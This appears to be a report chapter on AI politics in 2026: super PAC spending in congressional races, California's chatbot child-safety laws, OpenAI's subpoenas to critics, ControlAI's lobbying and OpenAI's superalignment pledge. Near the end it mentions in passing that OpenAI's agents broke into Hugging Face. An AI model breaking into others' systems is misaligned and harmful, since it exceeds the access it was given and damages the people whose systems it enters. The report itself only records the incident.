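Two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, founded Public First to oppose Leading the Future. Like Leading the Future, it has an arm for each party, Jobs and Democracy PAC for Democrats and Defending Our Values for Republicans. Its nonprofit, Public First Action, has raised $80 million. Half of that came from Anthropic, and some of the other donors are anonymous. Leading the Future's super PACs have to name their donors, but its nonprofit affiliate does not have to.

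Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Anthropic barred Public First Action from spending Anthropic's money on elections. The restriction has less effect than it seems to, because if Anthropic pays for staff and lobbying, the nonprofit can spend more of its other donations on campaigns. In practice, Anthropic therefore sponsors the network, even if its money didn't buy any particular ad.

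Guardrails Alliance is smaller and gets much of its support from technology workers. It had raised $11.7 million by mid-October, according to *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026). It also campaigned against some Democrats, and other Democrats warned that this could help elect Republicans less interested in regulation.

Meta focused on state elections. It planned to put $45 million into one super PAC and $20 million into another for California. Counts of spending on congressional elections exclude this money.

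### Ads that don't mention AI

Leading the Future copied Fairshake, the crypto industry's super PAC. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates*, Fairshake and its affiliates spent $133 million on congressional races in 2024. They supported friendly candidates in both parties and targeted a few opponents to warn others, including Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio, a crypto sceptic whom they spent $40 million to defeat. Leading the Future and Fairshake share a strategist, Josh Vlasto, and two of their largest donors, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz.

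Fairshake ran ads on whatever local voters cared about, and the AI groups mostly did the same. American Mission spent nearly $750,000 on ads that called Chris Gober, a Texas Republican, a "MAGA warrior" who would lower everyday costs. An ad for Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican whom Public First supported, quoted President Trump's praise of her.

Running ads about other issues made sense when few people were voting on AI. *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) cites research that ranked AI 29th of 39 issues in importance to voters. But if an ad is only about living costs, its candidate's victory doesn't show what voters think about AI regulation. The victory may still help the donors, because the winner knows who paid for the ad.

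### The Bores primary

The largest fight was over an open House seat in Manhattan. The district is safely Democratic, so the party's primary on 23 June 2026 would effectively decide the seat. Alex Bores was running on his record as the sponsor of New York's RAISE Act, and Leading the Future began campaigning against him in November 2025.

One early ad attacked laws like the RAISE Act (WYSU, 2026), but the ads soon turned to Bores's former job at the data company Palantir. One claimed that he had made hundreds of thousands of dollars from technology for ICE, the federal immigration enforcement agency. City & State (2026) reports that Bores's campaign sent a legal letter calling the ad's statements "false and defamatory". Bores says he left Palantir because of its work for ICE. Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale is a donor to Leading the Future.

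Public First's Democratic arm put $450,000 into the race in February, after Leading the Future's side had already spent $1.1 million, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026). One of Public First's ads praised Bores for writing the RAISE Act, so voters in this race heard an argument about AI safety.

News reports give very different totals for the race, mainly because they cover different dates and groups. Think Big's filings with the Federal Election Commission (FEC) show that its spending on the attacks grew. The FEC's *24/48 Hour Report of Independent Expenditures* (2026) from mid-February lists $1.22 million for the year, and a later FEC report lists $6.46 million by early June. Transformer's *Think Big* (2026), which compiles the filings, gives a final figure of $8.16 million.

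| Reported total | What it covers |
|---|---|
| More than $15 million (WYSU) | Groups on both sides, shortly before the vote |
| $21.3 million (Sledge) | The Leading the Future and Public First networks |
| $27 million (Rogelberg) | Those two networks and other super PACs that supported Bores |

Subtracting Think Big's $8.16 million from Sledge's total leaves about $13.1 million for Public First, which matches the "more than $13m" in Transformer's *What Alex Bores' defeat tells us about AI politics*. NDTV Profit, carrying a Bloomberg report, gives $15 million. Public First may have included in that figure costs that it doesn't have to report as spending on a candidate, such as polling, but the filings are the safer source.

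The race was more than a contest between two companies. Bores also had $3.3 million in support from You Can Push Back, funded by the crypto executive Chris Larsen, and $2.5 million from DREAM NYC, funded partly by AI workers. Employees of AI companies gave more than $450,000 directly to his campaign. An early count in Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* includes $57,500 from employees of OpenAI, whose president was helping to pay for the attacks on him.

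Micah Lasher, another state assemblyman, won with 39 percent of the vote to Bores's 35 percent, with most of the votes counted. Leading the Future had defeated its main target, but Lasher was a cosponsor of the RAISE Act. In his victory speech, he told the "two big AI companies" that he wouldn't take his cues from either of them.

### Did the attacks hurt Bores?

Bores was always the underdog. The retiring congressman, Jerry Nadler, and Governor Hochul endorsed Lasher, and the former mayor Michael Bloomberg spent at least $10 million to help him. Together, Bloomberg and Leading the Future nearly matched the $19 million that AI safety groups spent for Bores. An unofficial campaign finance dashboard, *Micah Charles Lasher*, records that one super PAC had also spent about $2 million against Lasher by mid-June.

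Bores's chances improved during the months of attacks. In November, he had a 10 percent chance of winning on the betting market Kalshi, and Lasher had 61 percent. The day before the vote, they had 31 and 68 percent. Both men gained as the other candidates' chances fell, but Bores's chance rose from about a sixth of Lasher's to almost half. His deficit in independent polls also shrank, from nine points in April to four or less in May.

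Public First's Democratic arm said that Leading the Future's plan had "backfired", according to The New Republic's *The AI Industry Is Spending an Insane Amount*. The attacks brought Bores publicity, and safety groups spent more than twice as much to help him as Leading the Future spent to stop him. But the ads may still have hurt him, since his rise might have been greater without them.

Whether Leading the Future's attacks cost Bores the seat depends on what the safety groups would have spent without them. Bores lost to Lasher by four points, so he would have tied if 2 percent of voters had switched to him. Eight million dollars of negative ads in one district could plausibly have moved that many. If the safety groups would have spent their $19 million anyway, the attacks may have cost him the seat. But if they spent most of it because Leading the Future had targeted him, he might have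 done worse without the attacks. The second case seems somewhat more likely because much of the money for Bores arrived late in the race, but the polls and filings are not enough to be sure.

### The November results

Leading the Future backed 48 congressional candidates, of whom 41 had won and two were in uncalled races when Bloomberg counted. Public First backed 17, of whom 10 won. Its winners included the sponsors of two of the best-known state AI bills, Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado. Carson called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts".

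Leading the Future's worst loss was in South Carolina, which Trump won by 18 points in 2024. Its network spent between $4.1 million and $4.8 million, depending on the count, to support the Republican senator Darline Graham. She lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". The network also spent more than $500,000 each to support Laurie Buckhout in North Carolina and Aaron Flint in Montana, and both lost, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*.

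Bloomberg reports spending of at least $54 million by Leading the Future and more than $63 million by Public First, though the second figure comes from the group itself. Together they spent more than $117 million by this count, while the tracker gives $79 million for all AI super PACs. Some of the difference probably went on state races and running costs. Think Big, for example, had spent $23.09 million by mid-October, but as of 1 December it had reported only $18.79 million as spending for or against candidates.

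Molly White, the researcher who runs the tracker, reports much worse results for the industry. In *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (2026), she found that the side backed by crypto and AI super PACs had lost nine of the twelve competitive races called by the morning of 4 November. She counts the two industries together, but readers can separate them using her notes on each race.

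| Race | AI money | Crypto money | Result for the AI groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ohio Senate | — | More than $64 million | — |
| South Carolina Senate | Nearly $4.1 million | — | Lost |
| Wisconsin 1st District | — | $1.9 million | — |
| Michigan Senate | Just over $1 million | $810,000 | Lost |
| Iowa Senate | $171,000 | $700,000 | Lost |
| Texas Senate | — | $1.4 million | — |
| Maine Senate | $810,000 | — | Lost |
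| Alabama 2nd District | $960,000, in the primary | More than $200,000 | Lost |
| Kansas Senate | $81,000 | — | Lost |
| North Carolina 1st District | $509,000 for Buckhout, in the primary; $612,000 against her | — | Split |
| Nebraska Senate | $263,000, in the primary | About $13.9 million | Won |
| Colorado 8th District | $600,000 against the incumbent; $977,000 for Rutinel, in the primary | — | Won |

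AI groups spent money in six of the nine losses, but they provided only about $7 million of the roughly $76 million spent on the losing side. Most of the rest was spent in Ohio. Leading the Future's network spent money in only one of the losses (South Carolina), Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative AI group, in four, and Public First in one (Alabama). Public First also spent money in the two clear wins. White's finding is therefore mostly about crypto, and it can't show that voters rejected the AI industry's candidates in particular.

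### Why 41 out of 48 says little

Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats, according to Stan. If a super PAC backed 40 candidates who each had a 95 percent chance of winning and eight who each had an even chance, it should expect 42 of the 48 to win (38 from the first group and four from the second), even if its money had no effect. Leading the Future had 41 winners, about as many as that mix of candidates would be expected to produce without its spending.

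Public First's lower success rate, 10 out of 17, could mean that it chose harder races. A fairer test would compare each result with the candidate's chances before the spending. This comparison matters for Public First's successes too, because Rutinel might have won without its help in a good year for Democrats.

Counting seats also gives small amounts spent on safe races as much weight as large amounts spent on risky ones. White's *Election results* covers spending by crypto and AI super PACs in the primaries for 88 seats. The super PACs got the result they wanted in 80 of them, or 91 percent, but only 72 percent of the money went to the winning side. A single race, such as the $21.3 million fight over Bores, can outweigh dozens of easy ones.

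Groups have reasons other than win rates to back candidates who are likely to win without their help. White thinks they do it partly to buy or reward loyalty. The money may also help donors get meetings, as the congressional experiment with "local campaign donors" suggests. After the election, Leading the Future's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, pointed out that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate. A group that mainly wants to block or soften bills can benefit greatly from the support of a few senators, even if its spending never changes who wins a seat.

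But not all the candidates have taken the donors' side. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on ads for Byron Donalds, who won the race for governor of Florida, but he came out in favour of state AI rules that its funders oppose. Think Big spent $1.13 million supporting Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat, who called for "federal guardrails". His position is less of a setback for the donors than Donalds's, because Leading the Future also says it wants a national framework.

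### Why primaries are different

Experiments on voters give the AI groups a good reason to prefer primaries. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2018) combined 49 field experiments, most of which tested whether visits, calls or mail changed how people voted. Kalla and Broockman's best estimate of the effect on voters' choice of candidate in general elections was zero, but they found effects in primaries and ballot measures.

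Party labels are the likely explanation. In November, most voters need to know only each candidate's party. In a primary, the candidates all belong to the same party and many are unknown, so an ad can provide most of what a voter knows about them. The experiments included few television or online ads, where much of the AI money went, so applying the finding to super PACs is an extrapolation.

According to UA.News, which relays TechCrunch's reporting, Leading the Future put $27.38 million into primaries because it thought its money would do more there to make candidates known and shape their views on AI policy. A seat that is safe in November can still have a close primary, so some spending that looks wasted in the November results may have mattered in the primary.

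It is hard to tell from individual races whether the money changed the result. Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat who co-chairs her party's House commission on AI, narrowly won her primary after Public First spent more than $1.6 million to help her. The race was close enough that the money may well have decided it. Al Olszewski, who lost a Republican primary in Montana by 30 points, blamed $877,000 in ads from the Leading the Future network and told the Los Angeles Times "I got crushed". A gap that large probably had other causes too. Candidates who win a primary can also lose the general election, as Buckhout did.

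### Has the threat changed how lawmakers act?

Super PACs might influence legislation without changing any election, by making lawmakers afraid to regulate. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a critic of the industry, says Leading the Future wanted to "intimidate" lawmakers into "not sticking their necks out", according to Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*. By June the group had opposed only one candidate, Bores, which suggests that it meant to make an example of him. Adam Kovacevich, who runs the trade group Chamber of Progress, told Rogelberg that both networks were partly sending signals to other politicians. Public First signaled that it would support lawmakers who wanted regulation.

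Good evidence of deterrence would show lawmakers backing away from AI bills because of the threat of super PAC spending. A researcher could compare members seeking re-election with retiring members, whom no super PAC can threaten. If members seeking re-election sponsored fewer AI bills after Leading the Future started in August 2025, and retiring members didn't, fear would be a plausible cause. Emails in which a sponsor tells staff to drop a clause because of the super PAC would be stronger evidence.

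So far, the evidence is mostly what people have said. In February 2026, Doug Calidas of the safety group ARI told Bloomberg that Democrats and Republicans were "scared" that the AI industry would repeat Fairshake's success. His job involves talking to lawmakers, but he also wants them to regulate AI, which gives him a reason to describe the industry as a bully. Some donors to the safety side told Axios they gave because they feared that industry money would silence candidates. This shows that the donors believed in the threat, but not that lawmakers did.

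Several politicians openly defied the threat of AI super PAC spending. Doug Fiefia won his Utah primary after criticising AI super PAC money, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026). Lasher ran on AI safety in the same race in which Leading the Future was attacking Bores, and Congress has continued to produce bills on frontier AI. These examples count against a strong deterrent effect, but politicians who gave in would be much harder to find, because a legislator who quietly decides not to introduce a bill leaves no record. The groups also don't have to spend any money when the threat alone works.

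The threat is probably weaker now than it was at the start of 2026. Leading the Future's opposition brought Bores more money than the group spent against him, and Brockman has dropped his second donation. Sherrod Brown, the best-known candidate defeated in Fairshake's 2024 campaign, won back a Senate seat in November despite more than $64 million in crypto spending. Alex Jacquez of Groundwork Collective, a progressive advocacy group, expects members to be "much more frightened" of voters than of pro-AI money. Still, Leading the Future has just over $20 million left and says it will spend again in 2028.

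### The Democratic wave and data centres

Democrats won control of Congress in November, which explains many of the results better than AI money does. Stan, citing Fortune's count of the closest races, reports that most Republicans backed by either AI network lost. If voters had judged candidates by their views on regulation, Public First's Republicans should have done better than Leading the Future's. Public First's Democrats did well while several of its Republicans lost, which is what a swing toward the Democrats would produce.

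Voters were also angry about data centres, the large, energy-intensive buildings where AI models run. *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, by Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, describes how Democrats in states such as Texas and Ohio used that anger against Republican incumbents. Stan reports that voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures. Those votes are better evidence of hostility to data centres than the congressional results, because a ballot measure has no party label.

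It is less clear how much this anger changed votes for candidates. In exit polls reported by the Daily Caller News Foundation, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centres "crucial" or a major factor, although the issue ranked 29th in the earlier research. Opinion may have shifted over the summer, but the questions also differ. People tend to call an issue important when asked about it directly, whereas in a ranking they have to weigh it against others, such as the cost of living.

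The two explanations also overlap. Graham lost in a year when Democrats were winning in unexpected places, and her opponent made data centres part of the campaign. The AI network's money may have hurt her by drawing attention to the connection, although most of the candidates the network backed in safe seats won.

Jimmy Gomez's defeat in California is harder to attribute to the Democratic wave, because he is a Democrat. Guardrails Alliance spent more than $1 million against him and $300,000 supporting Angela Gonzalez-Torres, who beat him. This is perhaps the best example of AI safety money helping to unseat a member of Congress in November, though it is only one race and voters may have had other reasons to replace him.

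Even where hostility to AI decided a race, the winner has no clear mandate on frontier safety. People who vote against a data centre may be worried about electricity bills, water or noise. A new member who owes her seat to them has good reason to restrict construction, but not necessarily to require audits of models that could help someone build a biological weapon.

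## What partnerships and advocacy campaigns achieved

Companies sometimes ally with their critics. The best-documented case is OpenAI's alliance with Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, over chatbots in California. It concerned child safety rather than the catastrophic risks that SB 53 covers, but Governor Newsom again had the final say. The dispute can be followed in public records from a veto to a law.

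### A vetoed bill and two ballot measures

In 2025, California legislators passed two bills on companion chatbots, which can keep up something like a friendship with a user. SB 243 required companies to respond when users expressed suicidal thoughts and to remind minors every three hours that they were talking to a machine. AB 1064 would have gone much further, barring companies from offering minors any companion chatbot that was "foreseeably capable" of certain harms, such as encouraging suicide or talking sexually.

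As the sponsor of California's AB 1064, Common Sense proposed the bill and organised support for it. OpenAI's lobbyists opposed it, according to KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot*. Newsday reports that the industry argued the bill could deprive children of useful tools such as AI tutors.

Newsom signed SB 243 but vetoed AB 1064 in October 2025, writing that it could "unintentionally lead to a total ban" on minors' use of chatbots. The word "capable" in AB 1064 explains his concern. A developer can make harmful replies rare but can hardly guarantee that a chatbot will never produce one, so a strict court might have ruled out nearly every chatbot for minors. Common Sense Media's *Big Tech Lobby Kills Critical Kids’ AI Safety Legislation* (2025) blamed the veto on a "relentless multimillion-dollar pressure campaign". Newsom's reason resembled the industry's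 argument, but he could also have identified the problem from the bill's text.

MultiState's *California's AI Chatbot Battle Moves to the Ballot Box* reports that Common Sense filed a ballot measure a week after the veto, reusing much of AB 1064's text. In December, OpenAI filed a rival measure that mostly repeated SB 243, which was already law. Under both measures, the one with more "yes" votes would win, CalMatters (2026) reports. If 60 percent of voters had approved Common Sense's measure and 62 percent OpenAI's, OpenAI's would have won and left California law roughly unchanged.

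### What each side gave up

On 9 January 2026, OpenAI and Common Sense merged their measures into the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act. Common Sense dropped its proposed bans on smartphones in schools and on minors' use of chatbots capable of sexually explicit talk. OpenAI accepted independent audits, a ban on advertising targeted at children and a ban on chatbots that simulate romance with them, none of which had been in its own measure.

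| Proposal | Main rules | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| AB 1064, 2025 | No companion chatbots for minors if certain harms are foreseeable | Newsom vetoed it |
| Common Sense's measure, October 2025 | Much of AB 1064; no smartphones in schools | Merged with OpenAI's |
| OpenAI's measure, December 2025 | Mostly the existing SB 243 | Merged with Common Sense's |
| Joint measure, January 2026 | Age estimation, audits, limits on advertising and emotional manipulation | Sponsors halted it |
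| SB 1119, 2026 | Risk assessments, audits, time limits, crisis procedures, parental controls | Newsom signed it |

Other child safety groups objected to the deal and to how Common Sense had made it. John Bennett of the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy (CITED) complained that Common Sense had negotiated alone with OpenAI, leaving out groups that had worked together on earlier bills. In LAist's *OpenAI-backed ballot measure draws scrutiny from child safety advocates*, he also pointed out that legislators would need a two-thirds vote to change the measure once voters approved it. CITED and another group warned that the measure's definition of "severe harms" left out emotional distress.

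In March, a larger coalition wrote to OpenAI asking it to withdraw the measure completely. EPIC (2026), which signed the letter, said the measure would limit families' ability to sue. By then, at least seven families had sued OpenAI over suicides and psychiatric hospitalisations that they linked to ChatGPT. The sponsors seem to have already paused the measure after Common Sense met its critics in February, so the earlier objections probably mattered more than this letter.

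### From the ballot to SB 1119

The effort moved to the legislature, where Senator Steve Padilla and Assemblymembers Buffy Wicks and Rebecca Bauer-Kahan wrote SB 1119. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's official analysis, *SB 1119* (2026), confirms that the bill built on the ballot measure's framework. This is better evidence of influence than either partner's own account. Common Sense Media (2026) said it had written the joint measure, while OpenAI (2026) told Newsom about its own "leadership" on it.

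SB 1119 also avoided the problem that Newsom had found in AB 1064. It would require companies to assess the risks to children and take reasonable steps to reduce them, but it would not bar minors from using a chatbot merely because the chatbot could cause harm. CITED and Common Sense supported the bill. Encode, a nonprofit that had campaigned for SB 53, also supported SB 1119 but wanted it to be stronger. The California Chamber of Commerce led a group of trade associations that opposed the bill unless legislators amended it.

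OpenAI probably got some of what it wanted late in the process. Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Tried to Lobby Gavin Newsom Before Kids’ AI Chatbot Safety* cites Politico's reporting that on Friday 28 August, legislators narrowed the situations in which families could sue. OpenAI's letter of support, dated the same day, lists seven provisions that the company liked, and the right to sue isn't one of them. Altman had tried to reach Newsom that week, but a person familiar with the matter denied that they spoke directly. The timing suggests that OpenAI knew about the changes, but not that it caused them, since the trade associations also wanted a less burdensome bill.

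OpenAI also cared about memory, the feature that lets ChatGPT draw on earlier conversations. The July version of SB 1119 would have required companies to delete a child's conversations within 48 hours unless a parent agreed to let the chatbot remember them. OpenAI argued that memory helps a chatbot recognise worrying patterns, and praised legislators for trying to preserve "responsible uses" of it. The safety argument is reasonable, though memory also makes it easier for a child to form a lasting attachment to a chatbot.

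Newsom signed SB 1119 on 10 September 2026. L.A. Times' *Newsom signs bills that aim to make social media, AI chatbots safer* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Pinterest publicly supported it. Mondaq's *California Signs Nation-Leading AI Chatbot And Social Media Laws* describes the law as the first in the country to require independent child safety audits and annual risk assessments. Lecher's *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media* (2026) reports that companies may also face legal liability if they fail to act on threats of self-harm.

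Common Sense got a law eleven months after the veto, but it gave up its strictest rule. OpenAI accepted duties it had resisted, but it had already introduced parental controls after the parents of Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide, sued the company. It had also launched a version of ChatGPT for teenagers ten days before it wrote to Newsom. Complying will probably cost OpenAI less than it costs a small competitor, and the American Innovators Network, a trade group, complained that the bill would burden startups disproportionately.

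California would probably have passed some law on chatbots without the alliance. Newsom had promised in his veto message to work on a new bill, and the Senate passed SB 1119 39–0. The alliance more likely affected the law's contents and turned OpenAI from an opponent into a supporter. The groups that Common Sense left out also deserve some of the credit. They helped move the proposal to the legislature, where they could ask for changes and later legislators could more easily amend the law.

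### A coalition with one funder

OpenAI pledged $10 million to promote the joint measure, according to the Wall Street Journal. By comparison, Uber, DoorDash and other companies spent $200 million on a successful California ballot measure about gig work in 2020, so negotiating with Common Sense may have been much cheaper than fighting it.

A political committee called the Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition recruited other organisations to the cause. The San Francisco Standard described it as "entirely funded" by OpenAI, but the coalition's website and its messages to child safety groups didn't mention the company. Some groups supported the coalition without knowing who funded it. Gizmodo's *Group Pushing Age Verification Requirements for AI Turns Out to Be Sneakily* quotes one nonprofit leader who described "a very grimy feeling".

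A long list of supporters normally suggests to legislators that many independent groups have examined a proposal and like it. The list is weaker evidence of this if the groups didn't know that a company with a direct interest was funding the campaign. The secrecy doesn't make the policies bad, and several became part of a law that OpenAI's critics supported, but it gave those critics another reason to distrust the company.

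### OpenAI's subpoenas to its critics

OpenAI had itself demanded to know who was funding its critics. In August 2025, while legislators were considering SB 53, a sheriff's deputy brought a subpoena (a legal order to hand over documents) to the home of Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel. Krietzberg (2025), in *OpenAI’s Legal Battlefield*, reports that OpenAI served two subpoenas, one addressed to Encode and one to Calvin personally. Calvin accused the company of legal intimidation.

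OpenAI issued the subpoenas in its lawsuit with Elon Musk, who was challenging the company's restructuring. According to thezvi's *OpenAI #15*, OpenAI wanted documents about any role Musk had in founding Encode, and any messages between Encode, Musk and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. Calvin said no such documents existed.

OpenAI's Jason Kwon replied that Encode had made itself relevant by siding with Musk in the case, and that having a sheriff's deputy deliver the subpoena was standard procedure. He said OpenAI hadn't opposed SB 53 and had only submitted comments on aligning it with other standards, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*.

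This explanation is fairly plausible for Encode, which had filed a brief supporting some of Musk's arguments, but less so for the others. At least seven nonprofits received subpoenas, and six of them had no part in the lawsuit, according to Particle News' *OpenAI's subpoenas draw backlash from nonprofits in Musk lawsuit*. Kwon said the company wanted to know whether newly active critics had coordinated with Musk and who was paying them. OpenAI may have sincerely suspected coordination, but demanding donor information can discourage donors whether or not the suspicion is correct.

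The subpoenas didn't stop SB 53, but they did cause problems for recipients. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, a small watchdog group that denied taking money from Musk, said insurers had refused to cover the group because of news coverage of the subpoena (*OpenAI thinks Elon Musk funded its biggest critics*). Some OpenAI employees publicly questioned the tactic. A group with a few staff may have to stop other work to handle a legal dispute that a large company could easily absorb, so the subpoenas could have weakened OpenAI's critics even if the company never intended that.

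### What sponsors of state bills say works

Advocates disagree about how much to ask for. Bennett says a group usually proposes something very strong, perhaps too strong, and then negotiates in the legislature. Jim Steyer, who runs Common Sense, said he would use any political tool to get most of what he wanted. His group tried both approaches. Its strong proposal, AB 1064, failed, but the group used the text for a ballot measure that OpenAI took seriously enough to answer with one of its own.

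Steyer's threat depended on having enough money and public support to reach the ballot. The joint measure needed 874,641 signatures, which few advocacy groups could afford to collect. A smaller nonprofit using his strategy might not have got a company to negotiate.

After the veto, Common Sense's chief advocacy officer, Danny Weiss, said the group needed to better understand the governor's concerns, according to Axios' *California's next AI chatbots fight* (2025). The governor had vetoed the bill even though his wife, Jennifer Siebel Newsom, had spoken at an event supporting child safety bills and called regulation "essential", as Tech Policy Press' *Inside the lobbying frenzy over California's AI companion bills* reports.

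Bereaved families also made the campaign persuasive in a way that policy papers are not. Legislators named SB 1119 after Adam Raine, and his mother spoke when Newsom signed it. In the experiments on state legislatures, messages from constituents likewise did better than lobbyists' briefings. Groups concerned with frontier safety will find this harder to copy, because the catastrophes they want to prevent haven't happened, so no victims can testify.

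### ControlAI's briefings

ControlAI, a nonprofit that warns of human extinction from superintelligent AI, has tried to persuade lawmakers one at a time. Its staff write to British parliamentarians they don't know, brief those who agree to meet, and ask them to sign a statement calling for binding rules on the most powerful systems. ControlAI also gives the public tools for contacting politicians.

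One ControlAI staff member held more than 150 meetings with British parliamentarians and their teams between September 2024 and February 2026, including 140 introductory briefings, according to the organisation's *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*. By March 2026, ControlAI had briefed 279 lawmakers across several countries and more than 90 US congressional offices (ControlAI, 2026). *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, an evaluation on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites ControlAI's own figure of 125 signatories to the British statement by 5 May 2026.

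Comparing more than 100 signatories in February with 140 briefings probably overstates how well the briefings worked. Some people may have signed without attending one, and parliamentarians who accept an invitation to discuss extinction from AI are probably more worried about it than those who ignore the email. The success rate would be much lower if ControlAI counted everyone it wrote to. Parliament's two houses have more than 1,400 members, so even if all 125 signatories sit there, they make up less than a tenth of it.

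Signing a statement is also easy for a politician. ControlAI has done more than collect signatures. It credits its work with two debates in the House of Lords and a series of hearings in the Canadian Parliament, at which its own staff testified. It also advised on an amendment that would let the British government shut down data centres in an emergency, and says more than ten MPs support it. The Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a private member's bill that ControlAI had drafted to prevent the development of superintelligence. Such bills very rarely become law, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI as ‘toolkit’ developed to support AI*.

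The campaign has won meetings, public support and parliamentary time, but apparently no law or binding vote. Drafting a bill for a willing MP is a clear example of the legislative subsidy that Hall and Deardorff describe, but it doesn't show that the briefings changed the MP's mind. In July 2026, *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (Ahmed, 2026) reported growing support among London politicians for treating AI as a security threat. ControlAI and news of what the latest models could do probably both contributed to this.

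ControlAI's reports need outside confirmation for the same reasons a company's claims about its lobbying do. A group that depends on donations benefits from looking effective, and it can document how many meetings it held more easily than what lawmakers would have done without them. Outsiders can confirm a signature or a debate in public records, but they can't easily tell whether ControlAI caused it unless a lawmaker's earlier speeches or private notes show that the lawmaker's position changed after the briefing.

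The group could produce much better evidence cheaply. It could list 400 parliamentarians it had never contacted, invite 200 chosen at random one year, and invite the rest the next. Before the second round of invitations, researchers could compare how many in each half had spoken about extinction risk in Parliament, keeping those who ignored the invitation in the invited half. If 30 of the invited members had done so and 10 of the others, that would be strong evidence that the campaign caused most of the difference.

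### The employees' letter

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, employees of frontier AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace" automated AI development (MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). They wanted governments and companies to be able to slow down if necessary, but didn't ask for an immediate slowdown.

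SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reports 1,134 signatories on the first day, and Willison (2026) gives 1,324 a few days later. The signatories included Anthropic's Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, also notes that senior executives signed, so the call had support from management as well as junior staff.

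OpenAI issued its own statement, which is reproduced in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. The company said that the world may "at some point in the future" need to pace AI development, and that it hoped to contribute to work led by the US government. OpenAI thereby endorsed the letter's aim but committed itself to very little, since it named no level of danger at which it would slow down and no date by which the tools should exist.

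Employees have an advantage over outside advocates because their companies need them and can't easily dismiss them as uninformed. The letter also made it easier for executives to discuss a slowdown without seeming alone. Altman said in a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). But he had called the break-in the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", so the letter may have had little to do with his remark.

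The letter had less visible success with the government it addressed. Two months later, six companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump, and news reports of the accord mention no tools for slowing development.

### Why public support doesn't become votes

Advocates often argue that lawmakers should regulate AI because voters want it. Hendrix cited a survey in which most Americans wanted more regulation, but Rogelberg cited research in which voters ranked AI below most other issues.

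These findings are compatible because they measure different things. Someone can want stricter rules for AI and still choose a candidate for her views on taxes or abortion. People can also say the government has done too little without specifying which rules they want or what they would give up for them. One person may be thinking of chatbots for children and another of job losses, and perhaps neither has heard of frontier audits.

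Suppose a district has 100,000 voters and two-thirds favour stricter rules, but only 3,000 would choose a candidate mainly because of AI. If those 3,000 split in the same proportion, the candidate who favours regulation gets 2,000 of their votes and the opponent gets 1,000. That advantage of one percentage point would decide only a very close race. It disappears if both candidates support regulation, as Bores and Lasher did in Manhattan.

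A ballot measure removes most of this gap, because people vote on the rule itself. In the same district, the measure would start with two-thirds of voters behind it, although an expensive opposition campaign could reduce that support. This advantage helps explain why OpenAI responded to Common Sense's measure with one of its own and then a compromise. The United States doesn't hold national ballot measures, so advocates of federal rules have to persuade lawmakers that enough voters care about AI to change whom they vote for.

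## What companies promised and lawmakers asked on safety funding

The campaigns over chatbots and frontier models were mostly about what companies may release and must disclose. They seldom addressed how much a company should spend on making its models safe. The best-known figure came from a company, OpenAI, which in 2023 promised a fifth of its computing power to alignment research. The promise proved hard to enforce, partly because of its wording.

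### OpenAI's 20 percent pledge

On 5 July 2023, OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a team that would try to work out within four years how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, led the team. OpenAI said it was dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the problem. Leike wrote that this was "not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023).

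OpenAI pledged a fifth of only the computing power it had secured by July 2023, so the amount wouldn't grow as the company bought more chips. It could spread that computing over four years at any pace. OpenAI also promised the computing to the problem of aligning superintelligence, without reserving it for the new team. In the announcement, OpenAI called the team its "chief basic research bet" but added that "many teams" would contribute.

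A company whose computing power is growing quickly could say it kept its promise of 20 percent while giving alignment a much smaller share. Suppose it has 100 units of computing power in the first year and doubles that every year, for a total of 1,500 units over four years. On a generous reading of the pledge, alignment gets 20 units every year, or about 5 percent of the total. On a less generous reading, it gets 20 units over the whole four years, or 1.3 percent.

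### What the team received

The team lasted less than a year. Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI told the roughly 25 remaining staff that it was disbanding the team and reassigning them. Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024) reports that OpenAI said the work would continue elsewhere in the company.

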